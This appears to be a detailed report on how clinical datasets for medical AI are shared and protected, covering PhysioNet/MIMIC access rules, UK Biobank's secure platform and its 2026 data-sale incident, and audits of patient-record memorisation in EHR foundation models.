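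The clause on code helps independent checking the most. The Toronto student can get the same records as the team that built the sepsis model, but without the code, the student would have to guess how that team defined sepsis, which patients it left out and how it filled in missing blood tests. Qiu and colleagues could rebuild an earlier team's cases almost exactly because that team had published its scripts.

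The duty to share code applies only to people who "openly disseminate" their results, so a company that trains a model on MIMIC and publishes nothing can keep its code private. The clause sets no deadline and does not require that the code run. It covers the code "used to produce those results", which for a trained model should include the training code. Clifford complains that researchers mostly post only the trained model, which is far less useful.

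In October 2026 PhysioNet began listing the publications that cite each dataset, with weekly updates. A volunteer could now check how well researchers comply by looking for a code repository in each paper listed for MIMIC-IV, although papers that use the dataset without citing it may be missing.

### Sending records to a language model

Testing a language model on MIMIC means entering patients' records into it, and the strongest commercial models run on third-party servers. PhysioNet's advice on using MIMIC with such models has become more cautious.

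In April 2023, PhysioNet told users not to put the data into ChatGPT or send them through the programming interfaces (APIs) of companies like OpenAI. Its *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) suggested four alternatives: Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Gemini through its Vertex AI platform, and Anthropic's Claude. Azure users had to opt out of human review because they were not allowed to let Microsoft's staff read the records. PhysioNet noted that Google did not train its models on users' prompts and that Anthropic did not do so by default.

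PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (24 September 2025) sets the current rule and does not name specific services. Users must not share the data with third parties, and no outside language-model service may store them. PhysioNet strongly recommends models that run on the researcher's own machines. Anyone who uses a cloud service must verify that it does not keep the data, train on them or let staff read them. PhysioNet warns that a service advertising "zero data retention" may still log or cache data, and that researchers should not use a service they cannot fully verify. It says it cannot verify outside services itself.

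Asking users to verify a cloud company's practices themselves is more honest than publishing a list of approved companies, whose terms can change without notice. But a doctoral student is less able than PhysioNet to find out what a cloud company logs, so verifying will usually mean reading the contract and choosing the right settings.

The rule is also hard to interpret. PhysioNet says that the data use agreement "explicitly prohibits" sending data through APIs, but then sets conditions for doing it. The agreement doesn't mention APIs or online platforms and only forbids sharing access "with anyone else". The most sensible reading is that a service is like a rented computer if it keeps none of the data and shows it to nobody, and is otherwise a third party. PhysioNet's catalogue supports this reading, since it includes two datasets, LLaVA-Rad and ReXPref-Prior, whose developers used GPT-4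 to process MIMIC chest X-ray reports.

Nobody at PhysioNet would know if a student pasted a discharge summary into a consumer chatbot. The breach might come to light if the student named the chatbot in a paper, which an honest student who had misunderstood the rule is most likely to do.

Many projects can realistically use local models. Burkin's de-identification toolkit, for example, ran its language model on one graphics card. But a hospital cannot run a leading commercial model itself, so testing one on real patients' data depends on the provider's promises about its servers.

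### Datasets made from MIMIC

Researchers often add material to MIMIC that others could use, such as diagnoses checked by doctors or questions with answers. PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) asks them to treat any such dataset as sensitive and to share it only on PhysioNet, under the same agreement as the source. If the dataset's name uses the MIMIC acronym, it also includes "Ext", as in MIMIC-IV-Ext-BHC, a set of notes for training models to summarise hospital stays. The guidelines also cover trained models, which may retain information about the patients in their training data.

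A researcher who posts MIMIC-derived patient data on a public code site breaks the rules, even if the file covers only a few hundred patients. Qiu and colleagues left readers to rebuild their MIMIC cases, but they could have submitted the finished cases to PhysioNet. Readers would still have needed a credential, and they would have avoided the small differences that come from rebuilding a dataset with newer software.

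PhysioNet does not apply the guidelines uniformly. Its catalogue lists MIMIC-IV-Ext-DiReCT, which tests diagnostic reasoning on clinical notes, at a level where users must sign an agreement but don't need credentials. ReXErr-v1, a set of chest X-ray reports based on MIMIC-CXR with deliberate errors added, is listed as open access. Staff may have judged that these files reveal little about anyone, but the catalogue doesn't explain the decisions.

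### Vetting the person and not the question

The best argument for credentialed access is that the data holder cannot turn away researchers because they might criticize it. A hospital that decides on each request can refuse or ignore a researcher who seems likely to embarrass it. *AmsterdamUMCdb* (Elbers, 2026), a talk by an intensive care doctor at Amsterdam UMC, lists possible reasons why hospitals hold on to their records: the records may bring in revenue or prestige, and an outsider might uncover poor practice. With MIMIC, a credentialed researcher who suspects that Beth Israel treated sepsis badly gets the same files as any other.

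The route also lets people try ideas that a committee might find unpromising. Ziad Obermeyer, a Berkeley researcher, told Merchant that when data are slow and expensive to get, "the ideas that die first are the high-risk ones". Around 2009, Tom Pollard, then a PhD student in London, needed records of critically ill patients. The hospitals there had plenty of data but were not set up to share them for research, so he found MIMIC online and built much of his dissertation on it. Pollard is now PhysioNet's technical director, which makes him a favourable example, but many students have presumably had the same difficulty getting data.

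Credentialing excludes some people. Staff look at an applicant's research background, so a journalist or a patients' group has a harder time qualifying than a doctoral student. The country block also excludes many well-qualified researchers. Roger Mark, the PhysioNet co-founder who died in July 2026, once said that data should be available to "essentially the entire world community of research people", but PhysioNet no longer applies that policy to all its data.

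The main drawback is that nobody can recall a copy to honour a patient's withdrawal or delete a name left in a note. Someone who found MIMIC tables in a public code repository, perhaps by recognising column names such as "subject_id", could have them taken down but would not know who had already downloaded them.

A committee would not necessarily prevent this. UK Biobank reviewed every project and signed a contract with every research team, yet researchers' copies of its data still ended up for sale in April 2026. The weak point was letting data leave, which MIMIC also does. The risk seems reasonable for tables of blood results, which a stranger can seldom match to a name. It is harder to justify for discharge summaries, particularly now that AI agents can search for matches cheaply.

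PhysioNet's managers seem to expect tighter rules. According to MIT Jameel Clinic's *PhysioNet at 25*, they hope to build a stronger oversight process and accept that privacy and security may take priority over openness.

### Contributor review and the Swiss HiRID data

PhysioNet has a stricter access level called "contributor review". It covers eleven databases, at least seven of them from Europe or Brazil. One is HiRID, which holds data on almost 34,000 intensive care admissions at Bern University Hospital in Switzerland, with a reading for many variables every two minutes.

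HiRID's terms are nearly the same as MIMIC's. Under the licence from PhysioNet (2025), users may not identify anyone or share access, and must contribute the code behind their publications to an open repository. They must also keep their training up to date, whereas MIMIC's users only confirm that they have completed it.

The difference is that someone reviews each request. Neither the licence nor PhysioNet's catalogue identifies the reviewers or their criteria, though the name "contributor review" suggests that the data's contributors do it. If so, HiRID is closer to restricted access, and a hospital could in principle refuse a critic's request. European hospitals may prefer this level because they remain responsible under the GDPR for what they release. Datasets with similar names can again have different rules. MIMIC-BR, which covers 31,789 admissions to a Brazilian hospital, requires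 contributor review, while MIMIC-IV does not.

### AmsterdamUMCdb

AmsterdamUMCdb, a European intensive care database, is shared in a similar way to MIMIC. According to DANS's *Recently added to EASY* (2019), a notice from the Dutch research data archive, Amsterdam UMC was the first hospital in Europe to make intensive care data available for research. The first release held nearly a billion observations on more than 20,000 patients. Applicants took a course and signed a form limiting them to lawful, non-commercial research.

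The hospital now also requires the signature of a practising intensivist (a doctor who specialises in intensive care). This could stop a team of programmers from publishing something that any intensivist would recognise as a charting error. No single intensivist can block critics, because a team can ask another, but the requirement excludes teams that don't know any.

Elbers also reports an opt-out for patients, and audits by patient organisations, outside experts and other hospitals. The privacy audit concluded that the data are anonymous under the GDPR, which would free recipients, including those abroad, from data-protection law. The reasoning starts from three imagined adversaries: a friendly researcher who happens to recognise an acquaintance, a rogue researcher who searches public information, and a rogue insurance company that uses its own customer database. Elbers then writes the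 risk as a product:

P(re-identification) = P(access) × P(intention) × P(re-identification | public information)

As an illustration, if an ill-intentioned person had a 10% chance of getting the data, a 1% chance of trying to identify someone in it and a 20% chance of succeeding, the risk of re-identification would be 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.0002, or one in 5,000. If the files leaked and anyone could get them, the first factor would rise to 1 and the risk to one in 500. The claim of anonymity therefore depends on the access rules as well as the data.

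The formula also fits only one of the three adversaries. The friendly researcher does not intend to identify anyone, so the product is zero even though the risk is real. The insurer can use its own database, but the last factor counts only public information. An audit could deal with both cases separately, but the formula alone would understate the risk.

A larger release, Van Gogh, covers 78,000 admissions of 65,000 patients from 2003 to 2023. It uses OMOP, an open standard for arranging health records, so researchers can more easily adapt code written for other OMOP databases. Van Gogh has no free text, which Elbers lists only as a future possibility, so its claim of anonymity is much easier to defend than a similar claim about MIMIC's notes would be.

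Amsterdam UMC first offered Van Gogh at a datathon, an event where doctors and data scientists analyse data in teams, and expected the final release later in 2026. The event's terms were much stricter than MIMIC's. Amsterdam UMC's *ESICM Datathon 2026 End User License Agreement for AmsterdamUMCdb* (2025) allowed participants to use the data only in January and February 2026 and only on Google's cloud, and prohibited them from downloading any of it. The penalty for a breach was €10,000 plus €1,000 for each day it continued, or the hospital's actual losses if those were higher.

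Participants also had to share all the code they wrote, whether or not they published anything. But they could send it to the database's administrators instead of posting it, which would not help an outsider check their results. A penalty gives people a reason to be careful, and the download ban reduces what they can leak, but both make the data less convenient to use. A two-month limit would also rule out most attempts to reproduce a paper.

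### PhysioNet's size and funding

In July 2026 PhysioNet's catalogue held 424 databases. Of these, 231 (54%) were open and 138 (33%) were credentialed. Another 44 (10%) required a signed agreement but no credentialing, and the remaining 11 (3%) were under contributor review.

These shares make PhysioNet look more open than it is for medical AI. Many of the open databases are small sets of signals, such as fetal heart recordings from five women in labour, while nearly all the large collections of hospital records and notes require a credential. Clifford put the open databases at more than 15 terabytes in June 2025, well below the credentialed total. Contributors added most of the datasets after 2020.

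PhysioNet has more than 250,000 registered users, though registering is only the first step towards a credential. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds PhysioNet. According to PhysioNet, two current grants are supported by the NIH institutes for biomedical imaging and for heart, lung and blood research, and by the NIH director's office. Companies such as Google and Amazon have supported PhysioNet's annual competitions.

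PhysioNet relies on one government funder, which leaves it exposed to American politics. Users already face delays in credentialing, and in October 2026 PhysioNet reported slower performance because of growing demand for data. It is moving to new infrastructure.

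## Sharing restricted data: review committees, agreements and secure platforms

Most hospitals do not publish their records on a site like PhysioNet. When their researchers publish a paper on an AI model, it often ends with a note that the data are "available on reasonable request". Other data holders let outside researchers analyse the records on a secure platform but do not let them take copies away.

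### Asking two Swiss hospitals for heart scans

*AI-based detection and classification of anomalous aortic origin of coronary arteries* (Shiri, Baj and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that detects a rare heart defect in which a coronary artery branches off the aorta in the wrong place. Some forms can kill young athletes without warning, and doctors who seldom see the defect can miss it on a scan. The researchers trained the model on patients from Bern University Hospital and tested it on patients from University Hospital Zurich, where it found 96% of the defects with no false alarms.

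A team in Toronto that wanted to check the Zurich figure would need the scans. According to Shiri and colleagues, that takes approval from ethics and data-sharing committees in Bern, in Zurich and at the team's own institution, "within a time frame of one year". The steps would be roughly these:

1. The team writes to Christoph Gräni, the author who explains how to apply, and says what it wants the scans for.
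2. The ethics committees decide whether the project is acceptable and whether the patients' written consent covers it.
3. The data-sharing committees decide whether the hospitals will release the scans, and on what conditions.
4. Lawyers for each institution agree a contract that limits what Toronto may do with the scans.
5. Staff in Bern and Zurich prepare the files and send them.

If each institution has both kinds of committee, the team needs six approvals before the lawyers can finish. At five weeks each, one after another, the approvals alone would take about seven months. The year in the data statement is presumably meant to allow time for the approvals and legal work, though it could also be a deadline.

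Shiri and colleagues also ran the model on an open collection of heart scans from 998 patients at a hospital in Guangdong. The model flagged 24 patients, and cardiologists confirmed the defect in four of them. They reviewed only the flagged patients, so nobody knows how many defects the model missed among the other 974. While waiting for the restricted data, a cardiologist in Toronto could read those scans and find out without asking anyone's permission. The researchers also published the numbers and code behind their figures, so readers can check the arithmetic but not whether a doctor in Zurich labelled a scan correctly.

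### How often requests succeed

In *Empirical Study of Data Sharing by Authors Publishing in PLoS Journals* (2009), Savage and Vickers asked ten researchers for the data behind papers they had published in two medical journals whose publisher required data sharing. One sent a dataset, four refused even after a reminder of the rule, three never replied, and two had email addresses that no longer worked. Ten requests are too few to give a reliable rate, and journals have tightened their policies since.

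In *Evaluation of Data Sharing After Implementation of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors Data Sharing Statement Requirement*, Danchev, Min and colleagues (2021) examined 487 clinical trial reports from three leading medical journals. In 334 of the reports, the authors said they would share individual patient data, but only two of those datasets were publicly available when the researchers looked. This does not measure how often requests succeeded. Many authors had set a waiting period, and others would release data only to people who applied, some of whom may well have received it.

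An author who gets a request for data has little reason to say yes. Preparing the files takes time, the hospital's lawyers may object, and the person asking may want to show that the paper is wrong. Authors also change jobs and leave the records behind. Some refusals are justified, for example when the consent form told patients that their scans would stay in the hospital. But the person asking usually can't tell whether a refusal is justified or just convenient.

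The Swiss statement is better than a bare "on reasonable request" because it names the bodies that decide and gives a time period. Hospitals could also easily publish a list of the requests they receive, with dates and outcomes, so that readers could see whether their offers to share data lead to access.

### Review by a standing committee

A large data holder can decide on access instead of the author. UK Biobank has an Access Committee and published rules that apply equally to British and foreign researchers, whether in universities or companies. A researcher's institution must have a record of legitimate health research and must not be in a country under UK, US or EU sanctions. Staff check each researcher's background. The project must be health-related and in the public interest. Ethox, an ethics centre at Oxford, reviews the applications, and the committee refers some to its ethics advisers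 or to a panel of participants.

The institution then signs UK Biobank's data use agreement, called a Material Transfer Agreement, which usually lasts three years. UK Biobank does not negotiate the terms. Researchers may use the data only for the approved project, may not pass them on, and must publish their findings and return their results for others to use. They do not need separate ethics approval, because UK Biobank's own approval covers them. That removes most of the steps the Toronto team would face in Switzerland.

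UK Biobank also monitors researchers after granting them access. Each institution reports every year on its project and on who has access. Staff check publications against the approved plan and their authors against the list of registered researchers. PhysioNet does not require these reports or carry out these checks for MIMIC.

UK Biobank's review became less restrictive over time. At first, the biobank released only the data needed for a stated question. In 2016 and 2017, after it had produced genetic data on its participants, it began to accept exploratory projects, in which researchers look for patterns without a question fixed in advance. This suits machine learning, but the team holds far more data than it would need to test one idea, so a leak could expose more.

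UK Biobank organises its controls by the Five Safes, a framework that began at the UK's Office for National Statistics in 2003. The table compares the controls of a platform that checks outputs with those UK Biobank used when researchers downloaded data.

| | Question | When researchers downloaded the data | On a platform with an output check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe data | Do the records identify anyone? | UK Biobank removed identifiers | No change |
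| Safe projects | Is the research acceptable? | The Access Committee reviewed it | No change |
| Safe people | Can the researchers be trusted? | Staff vetted them | No change |
| Safe settings | Where do they work? | On their own computers, which they promised to keep secure | On computers the data holder controls |
| Safe outputs | What can they take away? | Anything; staff reviewed publications later | Only files that pass inspection |

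### Working on a secure platform

UK Biobank started building its Research Analysis Platform in 2020, mainly because the whole genomes of 500,000 people take up petabytes and few universities could store that much data. Wellcome, a medical research charity, gave £20 million. An American software company runs the platform on cloud computers in the UK, and all approved researchers have been able to apply for access since September 2021.

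A researcher completes training, logs in with a password and a second proof of identity, and opens a workspace that already contains the data for the approved project. The researcher writes or uploads code, runs it on rented computers and pays for the computing. The platform is meant to stop the researcher from copying individual records, but it lets the researcher see them, since the researcher may need to do so to find errors.

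The available software limits what researchers can do on a secure platform. When UK Biobank decided in 2024 to move nearly everyone to its platform, medical imaging researchers objected that it lacked the tools they needed. About 200 institutions got exemptions that let them keep downloading data, typically until the end of 2026. A platform that lets no data out also blocks calls to commercial language models on another company's servers, so medical AI developers who want to use a language model there have to bring one they can run inside the platform.

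### What an output check inspects

Researchers using a secure platform need to export at least some results, such as a table for a paper. An output check is meant to allow this while keeping patients' records on the platform.

A file with half a million rows and a column of participant codes is easy to recognise as participant-level data. A scatter plot can be harder to judge because each dot may show one person's age and blood pressure, so a checker could ask for grouped values instead.

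Small numbers can also make people identifiable. UK Biobank's guidance on published results tells researchers to merge small categories, leave out very small counts or round them to a multiple of at least five, and to adjust the totals as well. Suppose a paper reports 212 patients with a rare disease, says that 209 survived and leaves out the number of deaths. Readers can subtract to find that three died. If the researchers round to the nearest five, they report 210 survivors, 5 deaths and a total of 215, the sum of the rounded numbers, so readers can't work out the exact number of deaths. For websites that let visitors look up summary statistics, UK Biobank wants at least 100 participants behind each number.

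A determined person could disguise records, for instance by saving blood results as if they were the coefficients of a statistical model. Trained AI models are the hardest files to clear, because a checker cannot tell from millions of parameters whether any of them encode a patient's data.

UK Biobank estimated that inspecting everything by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, which would cost £4 million a year at an assumed £50,000 each. If each of its 28,582 researchers took out one file a month, every checker would have to clear about 17 files per working day. UK Biobank therefore planned to use AI software that would clear the simple files and pass the doubtful ones to people. When the Oversight Committee reported in June 2026, the software was due between April and June 2027.

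UK Biobank had known for some time that it needed such a check. In 2025 it agreed with NHS England and the government that GP records would not go on the platform until one was in place. Hospital diagnoses and other health data already on the platform stayed available without the check.

### The records for sale in April 2026

On 14 April 2026 someone who asked to remain anonymous, apparently a researcher in China, told UK Biobank by email that its data were for sale on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. The same day, the *BMJ* editorial *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* by Rocher and Morley (2026) accused the charity of playing down earlier leaks.

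Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank, from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis or summary statistics that anyone can download. Three seemed to offer participants' records:

- One offered tables on all 500,000 participants, including diagnosis codes. UK Biobank traced it to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The lead researcher there said that a postgraduate who was not on the project had used a colleague's login.
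- Another led to Tongji Hospital, where the lead researcher said that a temporary employee had got in through a registered researcher's account.
- The remaining listing included a screenshot with participant codes from a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital. But the dataset that the hospital obtained from the seller had come from a different project, at a hospital in Shanghai. UK Biobank had no explanation for the mismatch.

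UK Biobank could identify the projects from small samples of their data, apparently because it gives each project different codes for the same participants. PhysioNet could not do this with a leaked copy of MIMIC because every user downloads the same patient numbers.

Since August 2024 the platform had blocked downloads of the files that UK Biobank supplied, but researchers could still download files they had made themselves. They could therefore open a supplied table, alter it, save it under a new name and download it as a "result". UK Biobank's rules and training forbade this, but no software or person inspected the files, and the company running the platform checked for unusual downloads only afterwards. UK Biobank also paid a contractor to search the internet for its data, but none of its monitoring had picked up the listings.

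Much of this account depends on what the hospitals told UK Biobank, which could not verify it. The committee also does not know why the sellers offered the data. UK Biobank said in *A message to our participants* that it had been advised that nobody had bought the data. This is only partly reassuring, because its contractor got an extract of real records linked to the Tongji listing, and the Beijing hospital got a dataset from a seller while investigating. Other people may have done the same before the tip-off.

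UK Biobank told the ICO on 17 April and the government on 20 April. Its full board heard on 21 April, a week after the email. Civil Society's *Research charity refers itself to ICO* (2026) reported that a minister, Ian Murray, told Parliament on 23 April that at least one dataset covered all 500,000 volunteers. UK Biobank had shut the platform that morning at the government's request. It emailed 28,582 researchers to tell them.

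Most participants learned of the breach from the news. UK Biobank began emailing them on 28 April and posted the last letters on 7 May, contacting about 425,000 people. By 22 May, 276 had asked to withdraw. Of these, 158 had confirmed, or about one in 2,700 of those contacted, while 109 were undecided and nine had changed their minds. Earlier press reports about Chinese researchers using the data had led to 166 withdrawals, so the sale did not lead to a much larger number. It may still have made other people less willing to join a study, which withdrawals don't measure.

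### Why vetting and contracts did not stop it

The hospitals said that in two of the cases, people UK Biobank had never vetted took the data using the logins of people it had vetted. A data holder cannot predict from an applicant's background check who will use the login later. The contract gave UK Biobank grounds to ban the hospitals, but only after the data were on sale.

An expert writing for the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, called the old arrangement a weakness "built on trust" and said that blocking downloads was the most important change. This seems right, because an output check would very probably have caught a file on half a million people, no matter who had logged in.

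The committee says that the check, once running, should make an incident like this impossible, but that applies only to the platform. In April 2026 about 1,200 projects still held data that they had legitimately downloaded before the rules changed, and the last of them could keep the data until April 2027. About 700 institutions had also not confirmed that they had deleted data from finished projects. Anyone with access to those copies could put them on a marketplace without using the platform.

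More ordinary leaks come from careless publication. Journals often require researchers to post their code so that others can check their results, and some researchers upload the whole folder, including participants' records, to public sites such as GitHub. The committee points out that this cannot happen if the records exist only on the platform. MIMIC's users also have to share code, and many keep the data on the same computer.

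A platform that checks outputs still has to trust its users to some extent. A user can photograph the screen, although copying 500,000 records that way would take years. *UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science* (*Nature*, 2026) accepts that remote access cannot fully prevent misuse by authorised users, and calls for real-time audits and proportionate penalties.

### The nine recommendations

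The Oversight Committee made nine recommendations, all of which the board accepted.

| | Recommendation | Weakness it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tell a standing committee of the board about an incident within 24 hours | The full board waited a week |
| 2 | Be able to write to every participant on the same day | The last letters went out two weeks after the news broke |
| 3 | Commission an outside review of data security | Hackers have attacked other health organisations, though they played no part here |
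| 4 | Review how researchers get access, and consider tougher penalties | Some controls depended on researchers following the rules |
| 5 | Set up a security team to look for misuse and exposed data | Existing searches missed the listings |
| 6 | Get old downloads deleted, and audit the deletions | Hundreds of institutions had not confirmed deletion |
| 7 | Stop all downloads of participants' records from the platform | There was no output check |
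| 8 | Commission research on re-identification with other data holders | There is little hard evidence about the risk |
| 9 | Decide how much risk the board will accept | Data loss was already the highest risk on its list |

The committee was not independent of UK Biobank. Its members included the chairs of the charity's Access Committee and Ethics Advisory Committee, and its secretary was the charity's general counsel, who was also one of the executives it interviewed. The committee appointed an outside risk expert and reported several failures frankly, but an outside inquiry might have pressed harder on why a check that was necessary for GP records could be delayed for other data.

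### Seven months without the platform

The closure interrupted running analyses. UK Biobank did not charge for the interrupted jobs or for storage. It first told researchers to expect access again in early May, but that proved unrealistic. People wrote in about missed thesis deadlines, conference submissions and targets promised to funders. Universities and companies complained privately to senior staff.

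In the summer, UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, announced a phased reopening from September. In *UKB-RAP*, Collins (2026) extended every project by six months and warned that researchers would not be able to download any results at first, not even a table for a paper. UK Biobank planned to add a manual output check with limited capacity later in the year and hoped to have the automated one by early 2027.

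UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* gave three conditions for restoring access to the Research Analysis Platform. Outside experts had to confirm that the platform was secure. The public bodies that supply health records had to agree to share them again. Researchers and their institutions had to be up to date with training, annual reports and deletion of old data. The last condition gives a university a strong reason to follow up on any old project that has not confirmed deletion, because that project could delay access for its other researchers. UK Biobank also planned to control uploads from untrusted sources.

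The platform was still closed at the end of September, and researchers were asking on UK Biobank's forum whether they could at least continue their analyses. On 22 October Collins said that an independent security company had found that the platform met the requirements, and that UK Biobank was waiting for approval from the government and the national data controllers, according to *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) in the Chinese business publication Caixin. By 26 November the staged reopening was far enough along that the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invited users to a session on 16 December about the new platform and what they would be able to export from it.

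UK Biobank stopped accepting applications for new projects while it restored access for existing ones, and aimed to resume accepting them in late 2026. According to its page *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026), UK Biobank will not add new data until the first half of 2027.

The closure also stopped independent checks, since nobody could use the platform to rerun a published UK Biobank result and outsiders without an approved project could not apply. Teams that still had their old downloads could presumably continue, so the closure most affected those who had moved to the safer system. One decision about a single platform can stop research in every country at once, which is a good reason to build the output check before the platform opens and researchers depend on it.

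### The regulator and the health department

The ICO sent UK Biobank questions on 21 April, and the charity answered by the 5 May deadline. On 29 April the ICO's criminal investigators opened a separate enquiry into whether someone outside UK Biobank had broken section 170 of the Data Protection Act, which makes it an offence to obtain or disclose personal data without the controller's consent. No outcome of either enquiry appears to be public.

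Both may depend on whether the records are personal data. Jon Baines, a data-protection specialist at the law firm Mishcon de Reya, told the BBC that the regulator would probably want to confirm that the information was truly de-identified and so not personal data (Mishcon de Reya, *Biobank data incident*, 2026). The records are almost certainly personal data for UK Biobank, which holds the key to the codes, but may not be for the sellers. If the sellers had no reasonable way to identify anyone, a prosecutor might struggle to show that they had obtained personal data, even though they had plainly taken data they had no right to.

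On 2 July the Department of Health and Social Care published *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), guidance for government-funded holders of human genetic data. It covers how they should decide on applications for access, what security they need, and what to consider when an application comes from abroad. It centres on the Five Safes, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026). Matt Westmore, who heads the Health Research Authority, the body that oversees research ethics in England, welcomed the guidance as a step towards more confidence in how people use such data.

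The guidance covers genetic data, but the records on Xianyu seem to have been mostly ordinary health tables. UK Biobank had never let anyone download whole genomes. The guidance may therefore not apply to a hospital that shares intensive care records and holds no genetic data for research, although the hospital could make the same mistakes.

### Patient data in AI tools at Weill Cornell

Records can also get out without a request to share them. On 5 November 2026 Weill Cornell Medicine, a medical school in New York, published a notice that people doing radiology research had entered patients' information into AI tools without the patients' permission and against its privacy policies. Stempniak (2026) reports in *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* that the school had found out on 6 September.

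The information came from two imaging and hospital sites. It included medical record numbers, scan ID numbers, dates and times of service, doctors' names, diagnoses and treatment plans. Weill Cornell stressed that it did not include patients' names, addresses, phone numbers or Social Security numbers. But HIPAA's Safe Harbor standard requires removing medical record numbers and exact dates of care, so these records were not de-identified by that standard. An employee with access to the hospital's system could use a record number to look up the patient in seconds.

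Weill Cornell said it had found no evidence that unauthorised people had seen the information or that anyone had misused it. It suspended the research, asked for all the data involved to be deleted and gave staff more training. Stempniak does not identify the people responsible, so it is unclear whether they knew the rules.

Access committees and output checks would not normally have applied here, because those controls are for outsiders who ask for data. Hospital researchers often have access to records through their work, and an AI tool in a web browser is easier to reach than a secure platform. A hospital can reduce the temptation by giving its researchers a tool that runs on its own computers. Once the data have gone elsewhere, the hospital can ask for their deletion but may be unable to confirm it. UK Biobank is in the same position with the 700 institutions that have not replied.

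## Releasing a model trained on patient records

An output check can stop a table of patients from leaving a secure platform, but checking a trained model is much harder. Training adjusts a model's parameters until its predictions fit the records. A large model can memorise details of particular patients as well as learn the patterns they share, and someone who has the model may be able to extract those details. In that case, releasing the model also releases some of the data, possibly to people who never signed the agreement covering the original release.

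The risk of exposing patient records depends on the type of model. A sepsis score with 40 coefficients, fitted to 40,000 patients, has too few parameters to store individual records. A nearest-neighbour model predicts by looking up the most similar past patients, so releasing it means releasing the records it was trained on. The risk is harder to judge for generative models with millions or billions of parameters, such as ETHOS and Foresight.

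### Memorisation and ordinary prediction

Suppose a model's training data included the records of a man who has diabetes and takes insulin. If someone gives the model his history and it correctly predicts diabetes, it hasn't leaked anything about him, even though his diagnosis is private, because it would predict diabetes for almost anyone on insulin. Suppose instead that the history contained only a sprained ankle and a flu jab, and the model predicted HIV for him but not for other people with similar histories. That would be hard to explain unless the model had retained his record.

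The test is whether the prediction depends on the patient's own record. In principle, a developer could train the model with and without the patient and compare the results. Differential privacy limits the difference between the two. Retraining a large model for each of 200,000 patients is impractical, so auditors usually compare patients in the training data with patients from the same hospital whose records the developer held out. If the model does equally well on both groups, it is probably predicting rather than recalling, at least on average.

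### An audit of a model trained on MIMIC-IV

Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, trained a generative model on the electronic health records (EHRs) of 228,508 patients from MIMIC-IV and ran three tests for memorisation. They represented each patient's history as a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs, test results and the time between events. They sorted test results into ten bands, so the training data contained no exact lactate values, and removed the dates. The training histories came to about 290 million codes, or roughly six for each of the model's 49.5 million parameters.

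The first test measured how well the model could reconstruct a patient's history. For 3,000 training patients and 3,000 held-out patients, the researchers gave the model part of each history up to the 400th code and had it predict the next 100. More context improved its predictions for both groups, as it would for any good predictor. With 320 to 400 codes of context, the model did 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points better on training patients, which is less than one extra correct code per patient.

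The second test was whether the model would disclose a depression diagnosis. The researchers chose 300 training patients and 300 held-out patients with that diagnosis. They prompted the model with the shortest opening part of each patient's history that no other training patient shared, leaving out the diagnosis, and generated 20 continuations per patient. They did the same for patients who had never had depression.

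In the third test, the researchers added a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's history and trained a separate model on the labelled records. Medical knowledge doesn't help a model guess a random label, so a model that does better than chance on its training patients must have memorised something about them.

The table shows results for the version of each model that best predicted held-out patients, and for a small model that the researchers deliberately overfitted.

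| Test | Training patients | Held-out patients |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations with a depression diagnosis, patients who had one | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| Continuations with a depression diagnosis, patients who had none | 11.0% | 12.0% |
| Recovery of the random label (AUROC) | 0.549 | 0.500 |
| Recovery of the random label, overfitted model (AUROC) | 1.000 | 0.500 |

The model was no more likely to disclose depression in training patients than in held-out ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.6 to +1.6 percentage points, so a large average effect is unlikely. The model also predicted depression in 11% of continuations for training patients who never had it, so someone using it to find out about a neighbour would get many false answers.

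AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates two groups. It is the chance that the model gives a higher score for label A to a randomly chosen patient who has that label than to a randomly chosen patient with label B. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A result of 0.549 means that the model ranks about 55 in 100 such pairs correctly.

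This memorisation is real but weak. By Stibbe and colleagues' measure, the model favoured the correct label by a margin of at least 0.1 for 3.6% more training patients (about 8,000 people) than chance would explain. The overfitted model's average margin was 0.97.

The researchers trained the overfitted model on only 1,000 patients, and it recovered nearly all their labels. This shows that the test can detect strong memorisation. Without this check, a score near 0.5 for the large model might have meant only that the test could not detect any. The test could still miss a model that had retained a rare diagnosis for a dozen patients, because an average over 228,508 people could hide those few cases. The overfitted model also shows that the large model's result may not apply to a registry of 1,000 patients with a rare disease.

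There are two other reasons for caution. The test measures memorisation in the original model only indirectly, because the labels were in a separate model, although the two models performed almost identically. The depression prompts were also deliberately short, and Stibbe and colleagues accept that the diagnosis may come much later in a history than the model's continuation reached.

### Prompting a model for sensitive diagnoses

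Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, tested another generative model, EHRMamba2. They chose it partly because it was trained on MIMIC-IV, which let them compare its output with the records of known training patients. Outsiders cannot make that comparison for a model trained on private data.

Their tests assume an attacker who can only send the model prompts. The researchers set the threshold for a warning at a sensitive diagnosis appearing in more than 30% of the model's continuations. Given only a patient's age, the model never passed it. Given the first 50 codes of each history, it passed the threshold for mental health conditions in 202 patients and was right about 72% of them. The model could have predicted these diagnoses well without having memorized the patients' records, so the researchers looked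 at individual cases. One patient for whom it predicted HIV had a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, which would make a doctor think of HIV too.

They considered another case more suspicious. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its continuations for a 48-year-old whose record showed little more than a history of falls and a short emergency visit. But heavy drinkers fall often, so the model could have inferred alcohol abuse from the falls rather than memorized it from the patient's record.

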